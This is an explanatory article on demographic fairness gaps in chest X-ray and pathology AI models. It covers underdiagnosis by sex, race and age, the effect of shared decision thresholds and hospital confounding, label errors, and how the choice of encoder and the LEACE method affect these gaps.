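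Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero zero-shot on about 859,000 X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, using prompts such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". In MIMIC, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the model wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. Among women, this error rate was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80.

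On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more accurate, on three findings, but its gaps between groups were larger than theirs. The racial comparison is fragile, however, because Black patients account for 5% of CheXpert's images. A test set with the same mix would have about 36 images of Black patients, and only some of those would show a given finding.

Self-supervision had no consistent effect on fairness gaps. A supervised network with nearly the same overall AUROC as CheXzero had larger gaps on MIMIC but generally smaller gaps on data from other hospitals. CheXzero had trained on other images from MIMIC. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, had already found that models corrected for fairness on one dataset were not consistently fair on others.

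### Shared thresholds and different hospitals

Groups with more underdiagnosis in Yang and colleagues' results tended to have fewer false alarms. This can happen even if a model distinguishes ill from healthy patients equally well in every group. Suppose that ill patients score 1.5 standard deviations above healthy ones on average in both groups, but everyone in group B scores 0.3 higher than their counterparts in group A. With one threshold for both groups, the results are:

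| Group | AUROC | Ill patients detected | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 80% | 26% |
| B | 0.86 | 87% | 36% |

A separate threshold for each group would remove these differences without any change to the encoder.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested this explanation on nine public encoders in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026). They trained a linear classifier on each encoder for each of 13 findings, with one decision threshold per classifier. When they pooled the patients from all hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of the 117 classifiers. Within MIMIC or CheXpert alone, it did not differ significantly in any classifier.

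Racial differences in the pooled result partly reflect differences between hospitals. All 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from MIMIC, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert. If a classifier works better on one hospital's images, the pooled data will show a racial difference even if the classifier performs equally well for every racial group within each hospital.

False positive rates still differed within hospitals. On MIMIC, the racial difference was significant in 107 of the 117 classifiers, with a median of 12 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. On CheXpert, it was significant in 54, with a median of 6. Among MIMIC patients under 40, the typical classifier flagged 28% of White patients without the finding and 13% of Hispanic ones. It detected 70% of White patients with the finding and 50% of Hispanic ones. A study that reported only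 false positives would therefore make Hispanic patients look better served, even though the classifier missed the finding in them more often.

The tests could have missed moderate AUROC gaps. On MIMIC, the median AUROC difference between racial groups was 0.060, compared with about 0.046 expected from chance alone. A difference typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. Age is an exception to the threshold explanation, because AUROC differed significantly by age within hospitals in 64 classifiers.

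Differences in age can also look like differences between other groups. False positive rates differed by type of health insurance in 116 classifiers when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within hospitals, but in only 18 when the patients were also of similar age. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays from people on Medicare and 28% of those from people on Medicaid. The racial differences were more persistent, remaining significant in 88 classifiers after the researchers held hospital, age band and the direction of the X-ray fixed.

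### Gaps in pathology

A new threshold can't remove a difference in AUROC, which is what Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, found for tissue slides. They trained classifiers on public collections of mostly White patients and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. With common methods, AUROC was higher for White than for Black patients by 3.0 percentage points for breast cancer subtypes, 10.9 for lung cancer subtypes, and 16.0 for a mutation in brain tumours called IDH1. (The researchers' hospital group gives the first figure as 3.7.)

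According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, giving more weight to underrepresented patients during training reduced the gaps only marginally. Self-supervised encoders reduced them more but didn't close them. The researchers attribute the improvement to the encoders' richer description of the tissue, not to the removal of demographic information. Some groups were small, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

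Here too, differences between hospitals could explain the results. Some of the training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection from many institutions. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) showed that neural networks can predict which institution supplied a slide in the atlas. Staining and scanning leave visible traces, and institutions treat different populations. A classifier may therefore do worse for Black patients because it handles some institutions' slides badly, and a probe for race may partly be detecting the institution. The Mount Sinai study limited this problem by using slides from one health system that were stained and scanned centrally.

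### Errors in the diagnostic labels

All these error rates are measured against the recorded diagnosis, which may be wrong. Suppose that 100 women have a disease and their doctors record it in only 80. A classifier that copies the doctors gets a perfect score, although it misses 20 women. A better classifier that also finds ten of the missed cases appears to make ten false positives. If doctors miss the disease more often in women than in men, the measured gap in error rates between them can be too small or even reversed.

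Software extracted many of the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, which adds another source of error. Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent if the labels did not mention it. If radiologists mention minor findings less often for some groups, correct detections in those groups will count as false alarms. This could explain part of the difference in false positive rates.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by including about 45,000 X-rays that radiologists or other physicians had labelled directly. The gaps appeared in those X-rays too, so the extraction software can't be their only cause. But direct labels don't remove errors that doctors share. Radiologists also provided the reference diagnoses for the comparison with radiologists, which may have made the human readers look fairer than they are.

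### Choosing an encoder by its demographic encoding

A hospital that wanted the encoder with the least demographic information would choose BiomedCLIP over RAD-DINO. Askari and Golnari's results for small neural networks on CheXpert show the gaps between patient groups that it would get in how often the classifier labelled ill patients healthy. Patients under 40 are compared with the largest age group.

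| Measure | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AUROC | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gap for patients under 40 | 16.7 points | 13.6 points |
| The same gap after LEACE | 5.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Gap between Black and White patients | 9.5 points | 10.6 points |
| The same gap after LEACE | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |

BiomedCLIP encodes less information about age than RAD-DINO, but it had a larger age gap and its diagnoses were less accurate. The gap between Black and White patients was about the same with both encoders. Sex was the most strongly encoded attribute and could be predicted almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's vectors, yet the gap between men and women was close to zero.

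Lotfinia and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They pretrained 22 encoders with different objectives and data, and also tested one with random weights. The median racial difference in false positives was 9.6 points after pretraining on race-balanced data, 9.3 with random weights and 9.2 with the public encoders. A gap of this size can therefore arise without pretraining, perhaps from the images, the labels or the shared threshold. The causes may differ between encoders, but changing the pretraining data did not narrow the gap.

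Encoded demographic information can still matter. LEACE cut BiomedCLIP's underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 by two thirds and lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02, so the classifier had probably been using age information. It also reversed the gap for patients over 80, whose underdiagnosis rate went from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients shrank, but the change was too uncertain to establish an effect. Askari and Golnari don't report whether more healthy young people received a false diagnosis after the edit, which would be likely if LEACE mainly shifted young patients' scores. Parikh and colleagues found that removing group information can itself create unequal error rates when prevalence differs between groups.

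The same encoder can also have different gaps at different hospitals. On NIH ChestX-ray14, both encoders again revealed age and sex, but the gaps were generally smaller. A probe can show a hospital which groups a classifier might distinguish. Chen, Verma and colleagues suggest using their map of organs to decide where to look for shortcuts first. The hospital still has to test the finished classifier on its own patients to find out whether those groups receive worse diagnoses.
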